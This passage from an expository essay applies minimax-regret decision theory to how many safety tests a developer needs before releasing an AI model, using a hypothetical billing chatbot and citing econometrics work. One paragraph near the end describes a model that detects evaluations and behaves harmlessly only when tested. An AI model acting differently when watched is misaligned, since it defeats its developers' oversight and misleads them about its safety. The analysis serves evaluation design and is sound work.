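This mixture proves that no rule can have a lower maximum regret. Suppose the developer faces a model drawn from it. Always withholding has an average regret of 0.77 × 0.001, and releasing on a clean sheet has an average regret of 0.23 × 0.0033. Both come to 0.00077, and no other rule has a lower average against this mixture. A rule's maximum regret can't be lower than its average, so every rule has a maximum regret of at least 0.00077, which is the maximum regret of the rule with d = 0.23.

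Statisticians call Nature's mixture the least favourable prior. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) shows that the minimax-regret rule is a Bayes rule under this prior, meaning that it gives the lowest average regret for someone who holds that prior. The paper also proves that the action the rule prescribes remains optimal after the data arrive, if the decision maker updates the same prior.

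We can check this directly for the billing model. If the sample contains no harms, the probability that the harm rate is 0.011 falls from 23% to 9.2%. The average harm rate is then 0.092 × 0.011, or 0.001, which equals the tolerable rate. Releasing and withholding are therefore equally good, so someone with this prior can let a random number decide. If the sample contains even one harm, the model can't be harmless, so its harm rate must be 0.011 and the developer should withhold it.

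Lim and Park propose using this posterior as a check on the rule. A developer that found no disclosures in its sample can ask whether it believes there is a 9% chance that the model discloses someone's details about once in 92 conversations. If it thinks the chance is much lower, it will want to release the model without drawing a number, and if it thinks the chance is much higher, it will want to withhold the model.

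The least favourable prior is hard to accept as an actual belief because it depends on the test plan. With 50 tests instead of 100, it puts a 13% probability on a harm rate of 0.021, but booking fewer tests gives a developer no reason to change its opinion of a model. Lim and Park make the general point that this prior is part of the decision problem and need not represent what anyone believes.

### Where the two rules meet

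The next table gives the maximum regret of both rules for different numbers of tests. The figures are calculated from the binomial formula, with p* set at 0.001 and a harm rate that can be anything from 0 to 1.

| Tests | Expected tolerable count | Point-estimate rule | Minimax-regret rule | Release probability under the minimax-regret rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.035 | 0.00097 | 0.03 after a clean sheet |
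| 50 | 0.05 | 0.0069 | 0.00087 | 0.13 after a clean sheet |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.00077 | 0.23 after a clean sheet |
| 278 | 0.28 | 0.0010 | 0.00050 | 0.50 after a clean sheet |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.00045 | 0.00031 | 0.69 after a clean sheet |
| 870 | 0.87 | 0.00018 | 0.00018 | 1 after a clean sheet, almost 0 after one harm |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00043 | 0.00018 | 1 after a clean sheet, 0.15 after one harm |

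A clean result is stronger evidence when there are more tests, so A falls and d rises. At 278 tests, the point-estimate rule and always withholding have the same maximum regret. The minimax-regret rule then releases with probability 1/2 after a clean result, and its maximum regret is half as large. At about 870 tests, d reaches 1 and the minimax-regret rule becomes the same as the point-estimate rule.

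At that point, releasing whenever the model passes every test happens to balance the two mistakes. The worst model to release has a harm rate of about 0.0021 and passes every test about 15% of the time. The worst model to withhold has a harm rate of about 0.00045 and fails at least one test about 32% of the time. For any small tolerable rate p*, the two mistakes balance when a model with exactly that rate would fail about 0.87 tests on average. If p* is one in 100, that takes about 87 tests.

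With still more tests, requiring zero harms becomes too strict. Even a good model is fairly likely to produce at least one harm in the sample, so the worst-case regret from wrongly withholding a model becomes larger than that from wrongly releasing one. The developer can reduce it only by sometimes releasing after one harm. With 1,000 tests, it would release in 15% of the cases where it saw exactly one harm.

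The point-estimate rule can't adjust gradually. One harm in 999 tests gives an estimate just above 0.001, so the developer withholds the model, but one harm in 1,000 tests gives an estimate of exactly 0.001, so the developer releases it. The extra test raises the rule's maximum regret from 0.0002 to 0.00043, because the rule now releases about 30% of models with a harm rate of 0.0024.

Manski and Tetenov found the same pattern in trials of up to 100 patients, with standard treatments that succeed 25% or 75% of the time. The maximum regret of the point-estimate rule, which they call the plug-in rule, rose and fell repeatedly as the sample grew, while that of the minimax-regret rule fell smoothly. The two were close overall, and nearly equal at each low point of the plug-in rule's regret. They concluded that someone who can't compute the minimax-regret rule would lose little by using the plug-in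 rule. For samples larger than ten, the maximum regret of a conventional test at the 5% level was typically about five times that of the minimax-regret rule.

Their reassurance about the plug-in rule doesn't apply to the billing model. A success rate of 75% corresponds to a tolerable harm rate of 0.25, so at the tolerable rate we would expect 25 harms in 100 tests, compared with 0.1 for the billing model. Moving the threshold by one harm, which makes little difference near 25, matters a great deal near zero.

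### Computing the rule for any number of tests

When the expected tolerable count is above about 0.48, the developer needs a computer, but not a powerful one. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a fine grid of harm rates on both sides of p*.
2. Pick a trial value of t. Its whole part is the critical count c, and the remainder is the probability d of release at that count.
3. For each harm rate on the grid, add up the binomial probabilities of all counts below c, plus d times the probability of c itself. This gives R(p), and from it the expected regret. Record the largest regret above p* and the largest below it.
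4. If the regret from wrong release is larger, try a lower t, and otherwise a higher one. Halve the remaining interval each time.

With 1,000 tests, t = 1 gives a worst regret of 0.00014 from wrong release and 0.0002 from wrong withholding, so the rule is too strict. At t = 2 the figures are 0.00043 and 0.00005, so the rule is too lenient. Repeatedly halving the interval between them gives t = 1.15. Thirty halvings of the full range, 0 to 1,001, locate the threshold to within about a millionth.

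The grid has to be fine where regret is largest. Manski reports a similar grid calculation for a trial with 145 patients on each of two treatments. If doctors adopt whichever treatment did better in the trial, the maximum regret is 0.01. It occurs when the true success rates differ by about 0.03, where doctors choose the wrong treatment about 35% of the time. When the difference is smaller, a wrong choice does little harm, and when it is larger, doctors usually choose correctly. If they use a conventional test, the maximum regret is 0.05, at a difference of about 0.08, where they choose wrongly about 60% of the time. For the billing model, a grid of harm rates spaced 0.01 apart would include nothing between 0 and 0.01, where most of the important cases lie, so the grid needs much closer spacing near zero.

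### When average regret isn't what matters

Bisection works because a threshold rule has a single number to adjust. Using a threshold rule depends on measuring regret by an average in which twice the harm counts twice as much.

Manski and Tetenov study a risk-averse planner, whose welfare is a concave function of the success rate, so a given drop in the rate lowers welfare more when the rate is already low. If the function is curved enough, threshold rules can be worse than rules that give the innovation to only part of the population at several different success counts. In an extreme case, where welfare falls very steeply as the success rate approaches zero, the minimax-regret rule never gives the innovation to everyone, however well the trial went.

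Under milder risk aversion, with welfare equal to the logarithm of the success rate, Manski and Tetenov find that threshold rules are still the only ones worth considering and that the minimax-regret threshold hardly changes.

*Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) also derives fractional rules, but does so by squaring the regret before averaging it, which gives large mistakes disproportionate weight. The optimal share of the population to treat then varies smoothly with the strength of the evidence. A developer following this approach would release the model with a probability that falls gradually as the number of harms in the sample rises, instead of randomizing only at a single count.

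Changing the welfare measure can also make the data useless. Guggenberger and colleagues consider a planner who cares about a quantile of the outcomes, such as the median or the 10th percentile, instead of the average. Outcomes can take any value from 0 to 1. If the known quantile under the standard treatment is above one half, the only minimax-regret rule is never to use the innovation, whatever the sample size. On the scale where a harmless use is worth 1 and a harmful use 0, withholding the billing model is worth 0.999. If release could lead to outcomes of any value between 0 and 1, a developer judging it by a quantile would always withhold. The developer's maximum regret would be 0.001, however much it tested the model.

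### Harder designs

Suppose the developer has two candidate models and can release either one or neither. With 100 tests of each, there are 10,201 possible pairs of counts. These pairs don't fall in a single order, so the developer can't just choose a threshold and has to solve the game against Nature more directly.

Guggenberger and Huang (2025), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, approximate these rules using a method whose convergence Julia Robinson proved in 1951. The decision maker and Nature take turns, each choosing the best reply to the other's record of past choices. Guggenberger and Huang limit Nature to a finite grid of states. The decision maker treats Nature's record as a prior and uses Bayes' rule to find the best action for each possible sample. This avoids calculating the regret of every possible rule in every round.

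The method also gives bounds on the minimax value. The value is at least the lowest average regret possible against Nature's record and at most the maximum regret of the developer's averaged rule, so the developer can stop when the gap between the two is small enough. Guggenberger and Huang apply the method to treatments with unequal sample sizes and to two innovations tested against a known status quo. The second application is the problem of the developer with two candidates.

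If the developer has already decided to release one of the two models, Stoye's exact rule for a fully observed sample applies. When both models have been tested the same number of times, the developer releases the one with fewer harms and tosses a coin if they tie.

If a coin toss assigns each test to one of the models, the exact rule can choose the model with the worse record. It scores the first model by adding its successes to the second model's failures, then subtracting its own failures and the second model's successes. Suppose the first model gets 60 tests and produces one harm, while the second gets 40 and produces none. The score is 59 + 0 − 1 − 40, or 18, so the rule chooses the first model. The rule gives a success by one model the same weight as a failure by the other, which makes sense if one succeeds about as often as the other fails. A developer that knows both models rarely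 do harm should exclude such cases from the state space, and would then need a different rule.

Tests often produce a severity score instead of a yes or no. For scores between 0 and 1, Stoye describes a method due to Schlag that randomly converts each score to "harm" or "no harm", using the score as the probability of harm, and then applies the rule for counts. A response with a severity of 0.3 would count as a harm 30% of the time. Under some conditions on the state space, the resulting rule is still minimax-regret. Guggenberger and Huang also use this approach, which they call coarsening.

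A developer may also want just the best choice from a short list of rules. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for this, called Hedge. It starts with equal weights on all the rules. In each round, it finds the state in which the weighted mixture has its highest regret, then lowers each rule's weight according to that rule's regret in that state. The answer is the average of the mixtures from all the rounds.

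With Hedge, unlike fictitious play, we can set the number of rounds in advance. If there are I rules and none has a regret above M, then 2M² ln(I)/ε² rounds are enough to get within ε of the lowest maximum regret that any mixture of those rules can achieve. For the billing model, the list needs only two rules, "always withhold" and "release on a clean sheet". The best rule is to release with probability 0.23 after a clean sheet, which is the same as choosing the second rule with that probability. M is then 0.0033, and about 1,500 rounds are enough to get within 0.0001 of the lowest maximum regret.

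If the developer lists all 102 plain cut-offs for 100 tests, including "always release", M rises to 0.999 and the guarantee requires more than 900 million rounds. Like the general bound for the point-estimate rule, a guarantee that covers every case is very loose when the harm is rare. The developer does better to remove the clearly bad rules before applying it.

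## How many tests are enough to treat the estimate as accurate?

A developer can treat the observed harm rate as accurate once it has run enough tests to expect about 12 harms from a model whose harm rate is exactly tolerable. The maximum regret of the point-estimate rule is then about 5% of the tolerable rate p*. Reducing the maximum regret to 1% of p* takes enough tests to expect 289 harms. For the billing model, where p* is 0.001, the developer would need about 11,600 tests for 5% and 289,000 for 1%.

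Whether a sample is large enough depends on the tolerable rate as well as the number of tests. A million tests are as inadequate for a tolerable rate of one in ten million as 100 tests are for one in 1,000. In both cases the expected count at the tolerable rate, np*, is 0.1, and the point-estimate rule has about 3.3 times the maximum regret of always withholding.

### The argument from very large samples

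Manski also uses regret to state the convergence argument for acting on an estimate. A rule is pointwise consistent if its regret goes to zero at every fixed harm rate as the sample grows, and uniformly consistent if its maximum regret goes to zero. Uniform consistency is harder to satisfy in general, because the harm rate at which regret is largest can change as the sample grows. For the billing model, it falls from 0.011 with 100 tests to 0.003 with 500. In the release problem, though, any threshold rule that is pointwise consistent is also uniformly consistent, because a more harmful model is always less likely to pass.

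The point-estimate rule is uniformly consistent, but so are some clearly worse rules. For example, a developer could discard nine tenths of its results and apply the point-estimate rule to the rest. Its maximum regret would still go to zero as the sample grew, but in large samples it would be about three times as high as if the developer had used all the results.

*Asymptotics for Statistical Treatment Rules* (Hirano and Porter, 2009) proves that, in large samples, no rule has a lower maximum regret near the point of indifference than the rule that acts on an efficient estimate. An estimate is efficient if it has the smallest possible large-sample variance, as the observed harm rate k/n does.

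The working version, Hirano and Porter (2006), focuses on harm rates whose distance from p* shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, because at any fixed distance every consistent rule eventually makes the right decision. Regret at those rates also shrinks like 1/√n, so Hirano and Porter multiply it by √n to keep it from vanishing. In the limit, the decision-maker sees a single draw from a normal distribution with known variance and has to guess whether the distribution's mean is above or below zero. The minimax-regret rule follows the sign of the draw, which corresponds to comparing the estimate with p*.

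This theorem holds p* fixed and lets n grow, so a developer can't use it to judge whether its own n is large enough. With 100 tests and a harm rate of 0.001, the standard deviation of k/n is about 0.003. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation puts more than a third of its probability on negative harm rates, while the actual estimate is exactly zero 90% of the time. Hirano and Porter also caution that their result concerns the worst case in a small neighbourhood, and that rules that are best in that sense need not be limits of rules that are best over all states. After 100 tests, the billing model's worst case is a harm rate 11 times the tolerable one, which is too far from it to be in a small neighbourhood.

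### A formula for larger samples

The normal approximation becomes useful once np* is well above 1. If p* is small, the standard deviation of k/n near the tolerable rate is about √(p*/n). Consider a model whose harm rate is z standard deviations above p*. The developer wrongly releases it if the estimate comes out at least z standard deviations too low, which has probability Φ(−z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expected regret is therefore

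√(p*/n) × z × Φ(−z).

Wrongly withholding a model z standard deviations below p* has the same expected regret. The product z × Φ(−z) peaks at about 0.17, when z is about 0.75 and the developer decides wrongly 23% of the time. Dividing by p* gives

maximum regret as a share of p* ≈ 0.17/√(np*).

Reducing the share to 5% requires an np* of (0.17/0.05)², or about 11.6. Reducing it to 1% takes 25 times as many tests. For the 5% target, the developer would need about 1,160 tests if the tolerable rate were one in 100, and about 116,000 if it were one in 10,000.

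The next table compares the formula with exact calculations for the billing model, with all values given as shares of p*. Always withholding has a maximum regret of 100% on this scale.

| Tests | np* | Formula | Minimax-regret rule | Point-estimate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 54% | 77% | 330% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 17% | 18% | 43% |
| 2,995 | 2.995 | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 7.5% |
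| 100,000 | 100 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| 289,000 | 289 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% |

The formula describes the minimax-regret rule well when at least about one harm is expected. It slightly understates the maximum regret of the point-estimate rule, because the number of harms that rule allows rises in whole steps. With 11,999 tests, the developer releases if it has seen at most 11 harms, and the maximum regret is 5.2% of p*. With 12,000 tests, it also releases after 12 harms, and the maximum regret rises to 6.7%. The exact maximum regret is 5.5% at 11,600 tests and stays below 5% only from about 19,000 tests.

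A developer who wants to keep the simple rule should choose a number of tests slightly below the next jump, which for the billing model means slightly below a multiple of 1,000. The jumps matter less as the expected count grows, because allowing one more harm is a large change when the limit is two but negligible when it is 200.

### Deciding in advance how much regret is acceptable

Choosing 5% or 1% is a judgement about how much regret to accept. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, use this judgement to choose sample sizes. They call a rule ε-optimal if its expected welfare is within ε of the best treatment's welfare in every state, which means its maximum regret is at most ε. The trial designer picks ε and then finds the smallest sample for which some rule is ε-optimal.

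They suggest setting ε to the smallest difference between treatments that would matter to a doctor. For the billing model, 5% of p* is 2.5 cents a conversation, or $25,000 over a million conversations, and 1% is half a cent a conversation. ε has to be small relative to p*. A target of 0.01, demanding in many medical trials, would be useless here, because always withholding has a maximum regret of 0.001 and so meets that target without any tests.

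The table gives their exact results for trials of two treatments that either succeed or fail, with the same number of patients on each. The "empirical success" column is for doctors who adopt the treatment that did better in the trial. In the next column, doctors adopt the new treatment only if a one-sided test at the 5% level finds it significantly better. The last column gives the sample size that a general bound based on Hoeffding's inequality would require for the empirical success rule.

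| ε | Empirical success | 5% significance test | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 145 | 3,488 | 1,840 |
| 0.03 | 17 | 382 | 205 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 138 | 74 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 33 | 19 |

Using the bound requires roughly ten times as many patients as necessary, so Manski and Tetenov recommend exact computation wherever feasible. Exact computation matters even more for rare harms. For the billing model, 278 tests achieve what the bound on the point-estimate rule guarantees only with 5.5 million.

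Trial designers normally choose a sample size by its statistical power, the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size. This controls regret only at that effect size. For example, 309 patients per treatment give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 in success rates. The test has a 20% chance of missing that difference, so the regret there is 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.02, but Manski and Tetenov find that the maximum over all differences is 0.034. Regret is highest at smaller differences, which the test misses more often.

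*Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment* (2019) applies the method to a trial in which patients with early melanoma had nearby lymph nodes either removed or monitored by ultrasound. The investigators enrolled 1,939 patients, accepting a 17% chance of missing a difference of five percentage points in survival. Multiplying these two numbers gives 0.0085, the regret they implicitly accepted. If chronic swelling caused by the surgery lowers a patient's welfare by a fifth, 488 patients, split evenly between the two groups, would have been enough to keep regret within that limit.

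A developer can find its own ε in the same way. Suppose it would accept a 17% chance of releasing a billing model with twice the tolerable harm rate. Each such release loses 0.001 per use, so the implied ε is 0.00017, or 17% of p*. Under the point-estimate rule, 1,700 tests meet this standard, with a maximum regret of 15% of p*, but exactly 2,000 tests fail it because maximum regret jumps to 24% of p* there. These figures assume the developer fixes the number of tests in advance and the tests are independent. A developer with a prior could choose the sample size by average regret instead.

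### Estimates against significance tests

In Manski and Tetenov's 2007 comparison, the maximum regret of a 5% significance test was about five times that of the minimax-regret rule, while that of the point-estimate rule was close to the minimax-regret rule's. Both results held whether welfare was the success rate or its logarithm, and the maximum regret of all three rules fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. The test had lower regret whenever the innovation was worse than the status quo, but this reduction was much smaller than its additional regret when the innovation was better.

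The factor of five follows from the normal approximation. A one-sided 5% test adopts the innovation only if the estimate beats the status quo by 1.645 standard deviations, so it rejects an innovation that is truly z standard deviations better with probability Φ(1.645 − z). The largest value of z × Φ(1.645 − z) is about 0.84, which is 4.9 times 0.17. Since regret falls with the square root of the sample size, the test needs about 24 times as many patients to reach the same maximum regret. The table above shows the same ratio, 3,488 to 145. Tetenov (2017), in *Choosing sample size in randomized experiments*, rounds these figures to five times the regret and 25 times the sample.

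In an early trial of the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir for severe COVID-19, 19 of the 99 patients who received the drugs died, compared with 25 of the 100 who received only standard care. The difference was not statistically significant, and the investigators concluded that the drugs had no benefit. Manski and Tetenov (2020), in *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs*, calculate that with 100 patients in each group, relying on a conventional two-sided test has a maximum regret of 0.071, or about seven additional deaths per 100 patients. Choosing the treatment with fewer deaths in the trial has a maximum regret of 0.012. The test would need about 4,000 patients in each group to do as well.

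These results don't show that a developer should trust an estimate from 100 tests when the tolerable harm rate is one in 1,000. The lowest tolerable harm rate in the 2007 comparison was 0.25, so a trial of ten patients would have an expected 2.5 harms at that rate. The billing model needs 2,500 tests to reach the same expected count at its tolerable rate, and 25,000 to match a trial of 100 patients. Manski and Tetenov computed the minimax-regret rule for status-quo success rates as low as 0.01 to see whether the shape of the welfare function changed the rule, but they reported no regret figures at those rates.

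With 100 tests of the billing model, the ranking of the two simple rules reverses. No result from 100 tests can show at the 5% level that the harm rate is below 0.001, so a developer who requires significance always withholds the model. Always withholding has less than a third of the maximum regret of the point-estimate rule.

### Requiring statistical proof of safety

Many people would say that a developer has tested enough when it can show, with 95% confidence, that the harm rate is below the tolerable one. As a decision rule, this means releasing only if the 95% upper confidence bound is below p*. After k harms, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) upper bound is the harm rate at which k or fewer harms would have a probability of only 5%. For a clean sheet, it solves

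(1 − p)^n = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur, who credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, calculates that no harms in 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174. A clean sheet on 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest of the eight evaluation suites in Kaur's review, gives 0.14%.

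Kaur also calculates the probability of "false certification", in which a model with a given harm rate produces no harms during testing. At a harm rate of 0.1%, this probability is 59% for a 520-prompt benchmark and 12% for one with 2,100 prompts. Keeping it below 5% takes 299 tests at a harm rate of 1%, 2,995 at 0.1% and 29,956 at 0.01%. Although 299 clean tests are enough to put one model's harm rate below 1%, a developer comparing two models needs about 3,679 prompts for each to have an 80% chance of detecting that the new model has halved a harm rate of 1%.

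A developer that requires 95% confidence can never release the billing model with fewer than 2,995 tests, so running fewer cannot change its decision. With 2,995 tests, it can release the model if none of them produces a harm. To release it after one harm, the developer needs about 4,740 tests. The point-estimate rule allows release after up to two harms in 2,995 tests. The table shows how often each rule leads to release at that sample size.

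| True harm rate | Better decision | Upper bound below p* | Point-estimate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | release | 74% | over 99% |
| 0.0005 | release | 22% | 81% |
| 0.001 | either | 5% | 42% |
| 0.0015 | withhold | 1% | 17% |
| 0.002 | withhold | 0.2% | 6% |

The confidence rule's maximum regret is about 0.00042, or 21 cents a conversation, and occurs when the rule withholds models whose harm rate is about a third of the tolerable rate. The point-estimate rule's maximum regret is about 0.00011, or five cents a conversation.

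In return, the confidence rule protects the developer much better against wrongly releasing a model. Its largest regret from wrong release is about 0.000006, compared with about 0.00009 under the point-estimate rule, a saving of about four cents a conversation in the worst case. A model whose harm rate exceeds the tolerable rate has at most a 5% chance of release under the confidence rule, while the point-estimate rule releases a model just above that rate about 42% of the time.

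This guarantee concerns whether the evidence proves the model tolerable, not which decision loses least. The 5% limit is hardest to meet at a harm rate of exactly p*, where the two decisions are equally good and a mistake causes no loss. Hirano and Porter's large-sample results also cover a decision-maker who cares only about whether a decision is wrong, not about the size of the loss. For such a person, a 5% test is the minimax rule if any wrong release is 19 times as bad as any wrong withholding. A regulator that has promised the public not to approve any model above a certain harm rate might think this way, but it would be a strange view for a developer that has already put a price on each harm.

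A better argument for putting the burden of proof on release is that a company testing its own product has a financial conflict of interest. Manski and Tetenov grant that one might reasonably favour standard care when it is known to work well. They defend treating both options equally in the COVID-19 trials partly because standard care was itself new and untested. They also limit this defence to trials that report all the outcomes that matter to patients and involve no financial conflict of interest. An outsider could therefore reasonably require stronger test evidence from the company than the point-estimate rule does.

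If the developer instead worries that $500 understates the harm of a disclosure, it should raise L, which lowers p*. Releasing only after 2,995 clean tests is the minimax-regret rule when the tolerable rate is about 0.00029, which corresponds to a cost of about $1,700 per disclosure.

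## What if the tests do not resemble real use?

Running more tests doesn't make up for tests that differ from real use. Suppose the developer of the billing model never tests 5% of the ways people will use it and knows nothing about the harm rate there. If tests of the other 95% find no harm, the minimax-regret rule withholds the model with probability 0.98. Its maximum regret is 0.00098, whether the developer has run 20 tests or 20 million. The point-estimate rule releases the model, and its regret can be 50 times as large.

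The calculations so far assume that the tests are independent draws from real use and that the developer scores them without error. Red-team tests rarely meet these conditions.

### Attacks fill the tests but not the traffic

Testers spend much of their time attacking the model, while most customers only want to know why their bill went up. If request type j makes up a share w_j of the traffic and produces harm at rate p_j, the harm rate in real use is

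p = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + … + w_J p_J.

Suppose one request in 10,000 to the billing model is an attack, and attacks succeed 2% of the time. Attacks then add 0.0001 × 0.02, or two in a million, to the harm rate. That is 1/500 of the tolerable rate.

A developer that runs 100 attacks will see about two harms. Under the point-estimate rule, the developer compares 0.02 with 0.001 and withholds the model. The minimax-regret rule for 100 tests also requires withholding it, as it does after any harm. If ordinary requests are harmless, withholding the model loses almost the full 50 cents a conversation. Even if every attack succeeded, attacks would add only 0.0001 to the overall harm rate, so no result from these tests could by itself make release the wrong decision.

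The developer can correct for this by weighting each type of request by its share of the traffic. Suppose attacks make up 0.01% of traffic, and the developer runs 50 ordinary tests and 50 attacks, and one attack succeeds. The unweighted estimate is 0.01 and the weighted one is 0.000002, so the point-estimate rule now releases the model. The minimax-regret rule releases it with a probability of about 0.13, as it would after 50 clean tests, because only 50 of the tests cover the other 99.99% of traffic.

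A test can be well designed even if attacks are much more common in it than in real use. Suppose attacks make up 1% of real traffic, and the developer already knows that ordinary requests are harmless. The model is then tolerable if at most 10% of attacks succeed. At that success rate, 100 attacks would produce ten harms on average, while 100 requests drawn from all traffic would produce 0.1. With a test of 100 attacks, the point-estimate rule allows up to ten harms, and its maximum regret falls from 330% of p* to about 7%. But if attacks are actually 5% of traffic, the tolerable success rate is only 2%, and a developer that used 10% will release models it shouldn't.

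The tolerable rate also depends on the cost of each harm. At $250,000 per harm instead of $500, it would be two in a million, and the rare attacks in the first example would reach that limit on their own.

Kaur compared two public collections of harmful test requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 ordinary queries that people had sent to chatbots. On a measure based on the words used, prompts within the collections had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the ordinary queries. A measure based on a neural network's representation of each sentence gave 0.19 and 0.055. These figures don't show how well the collections match real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public set of real attacks to compare them with.

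Kaur also points out that finding no harm on test prompts sets no upper limit on the harm rate in real use, unless the developer assumes some link between the tests and real use. All the harm could come from a kind of request that is almost absent from the tests but makes up nearly all of the traffic.

A company can justify such an assumption by taking its tests from real use. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes that model's reply and has the new model write another. The frequency of bad replies is an estimate of their rate after release, and the company can check that estimate once the model is out. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that this method did much better than the baselines for types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A company launching its first product has no earlier conversations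 to replay.

Replayed conversations also look less like tests. In the same paper, the model identified conversations as evaluations about as often in the simulation as in real use, which was not true of traditional tests. OpenAI writes elsewhere that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

Suppose the billing model detects that 90 of 100 tests are tests and never does harm in those 90. The developer has then in effect run ten tests. If the developer knew this and saw no harm in any test, the minimax-regret rule would release the model with probability 0.03. A developer unaware of the detection would still use 0.23, and its maximum regret would be about 0.008, eight times that of always withholding. The rule protects a developer only against the possibilities included in the calculation, and this calculation left out test detection.

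### Use that no test covers

Suppose the developer tests the billing model only in English, but 5% of customers write in other languages. Long experience has shown that the model is harmless in English, but the developer knows nothing about how it behaves in the other languages. The overall harm rate could be anything from 0, if the model never does harm in those languages, to 0.05, if it always does. Economists call this partial identification, because even unlimited testing in English would only narrow the harm rate to a range.

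If the developer releases the model with probability r, its largest expected regret from wrong release is r × 0.049 and its largest expected regret from wrong withholding is (1 − r) × 0.001. The two are equal when r is 0.02. In general, with a harm rate between p_m and p_M, Proposition 2 in Manski's paper on surveillance and aggressive treatment gives

probability of withholding = (p_M − p*)/(p_M − p_m)

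maximum regret = (p* − p_m)(p_M − p*)/(p_M − p_m).

Manski derived this for a clinician who has uninformative data but can use a random number to choose. For the billing model, the formulas give 0.98 and 0.00098.

The table repeats the calculation for other gaps in coverage, assuming that the tested use is harmless.

| Share of use never tested | Release probability under the minimax-regret rule | Its maximum regret | Maximum regret of the point-estimate rule | Tests beyond which more are worthless |
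|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.50 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 998 |
| 0.5% | 0.20 | 0.0008 | 0.004 | 249 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.0009 | 0.009 | 110 |
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.00098 | 0.049 | 20 |

The last column is for a developer that doesn't know the tested use is harmless and has to find out by testing. Write u for the untested share and θ for the harm rate in the tested use. The worst case for release is that the untested use always does harm. If the developer releases with probability p*/u after a clean sheet, its expected regret is then

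(p*/u) × [u − p* + (1 − u)θ] × (1 − θ)^n.

With few tests, this is largest at some θ above zero, so further tests would help. Once n reaches (1 − u)/(u − p*), it is largest at θ = 0. The worst case is then a model that is harmless wherever the developer tests it, so it passes any number of tests. When the gap is 5%, the worst case changes to this model at the 20th test.

Small gaps in test coverage matter a lot when the harm is rare. A developer with unlimited tests that miss 0.43% of use has the same maximum regret as one with 100 tests that cover all use.

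Assumptions about the untested use can help the developer decide. If the developer can show that the harm rate in other languages is at most 2%, the overall rate is at most 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.001, and releasing the model is right. More tests in English don't help to establish that limit, but the developer might get it from a small trial in the other languages, or from evidence that the model handles account details the same way in every language.

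In 2007, Stoye found that learning stops in the same way in a choice between two treatments when part of the population never enters the trial. If at least half of the population is missing, the sample size does not affect maximum regret. If less is missing, more observations reduce maximum regret only up to some finite sample size, after which it stays at half the missing share. With 5% missing, Stoye's formula implies that maximum regret stops falling after about 570 observations.

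Stoye also proved that a small enough gap can be ignored, because the best rule for complete data is still a minimax-regret rule. By the same formula, the gap can be up to 11% with 100 observations, 3.8% with 1,000 and 1.2% with 10,000. The limit shrinks because sampling error falls as the trial grows, while the error from the missing people stays the same.

These percentages don't carry over to releasing a model, because Stoye's planner knows nothing in advance about either treatment, and missing patients could favour either one. For the billing model, a developer can ignore a gap only if it is small compared with the tolerable harm rate. With 100 tests, a gap of 0.1% lowers the probability of release after no failures from 0.23 to 0.21 and raises the maximum regret from 0.00077 to 0.00079, so a developer could ignore it. Once the gap reaches about 1.1%, running more tests no longer helps.

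Stoye shows that a decision-maker that doesn't know how large the gap is should assume the largest gap it considers possible. If a developer can't rule out that its tests miss all real use, Proposition 2 gives a release probability of 0.001, whatever the test results.

### Decision rules when the data leave a range

With complete coverage, the developer could discard every rule except the threshold rules, but this is not possible under partial identification. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) prove that every decision rule is then admissible when the estimates have normally distributed errors. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some.

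In the release problem with complete coverage, releasing the model only after exactly one harm is a worse rule than releasing it with probability 0.1 after no harms. Now suppose that 5% of use is untested and always harmful, while the tested use has a harm rate of 0.0005. Releasing the model is then wrong, and with 100 tests the first rule releases it 4.8% of the time and the second 9.5%. Because the first rule does better in this case, the developer can no longer reject it without choosing a criterion such as minimax regret.

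Montiel Olea and colleagues also prove that maximin keeps the status quo whatever the data show, as it did for the billing model with complete coverage. Minimax regret uses the data, but more than one rule may satisfy it. In their main example, a government considers a policy that other countries have tried, and assumes that the policy's effect at home differs from its effect in the most similar country by at most a fixed amount. If this amount is less than about 1.25 standard errors of that country's estimate, the only minimax-regret rule is to adopt the policy when a weighted sum of the estimates is positive. If it is larger, there are infinitely many minimax-regret rules, and none is a simple cut-off of this kind.

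They suggest choosing the rule that randomizes least often. It randomizes only when the estimated range of effects includes both benefit and harm, and otherwise adopts or rejects the policy outright.

For large test sets, we can use 1.25 standard errors as a rough guide. With 100,000 tests and a harm rate near 0.001, the standard error is about 0.0001. The developer can then use a plain cut-off if the rate in real use differs from the rate in tests by at most 0.000125, or an eighth of the tolerable rate. With a million tests, the margin is only 4% of the tolerable rate. A developer that runs more tests therefore needs them to match real use more closely before it can treat the result as accurate.

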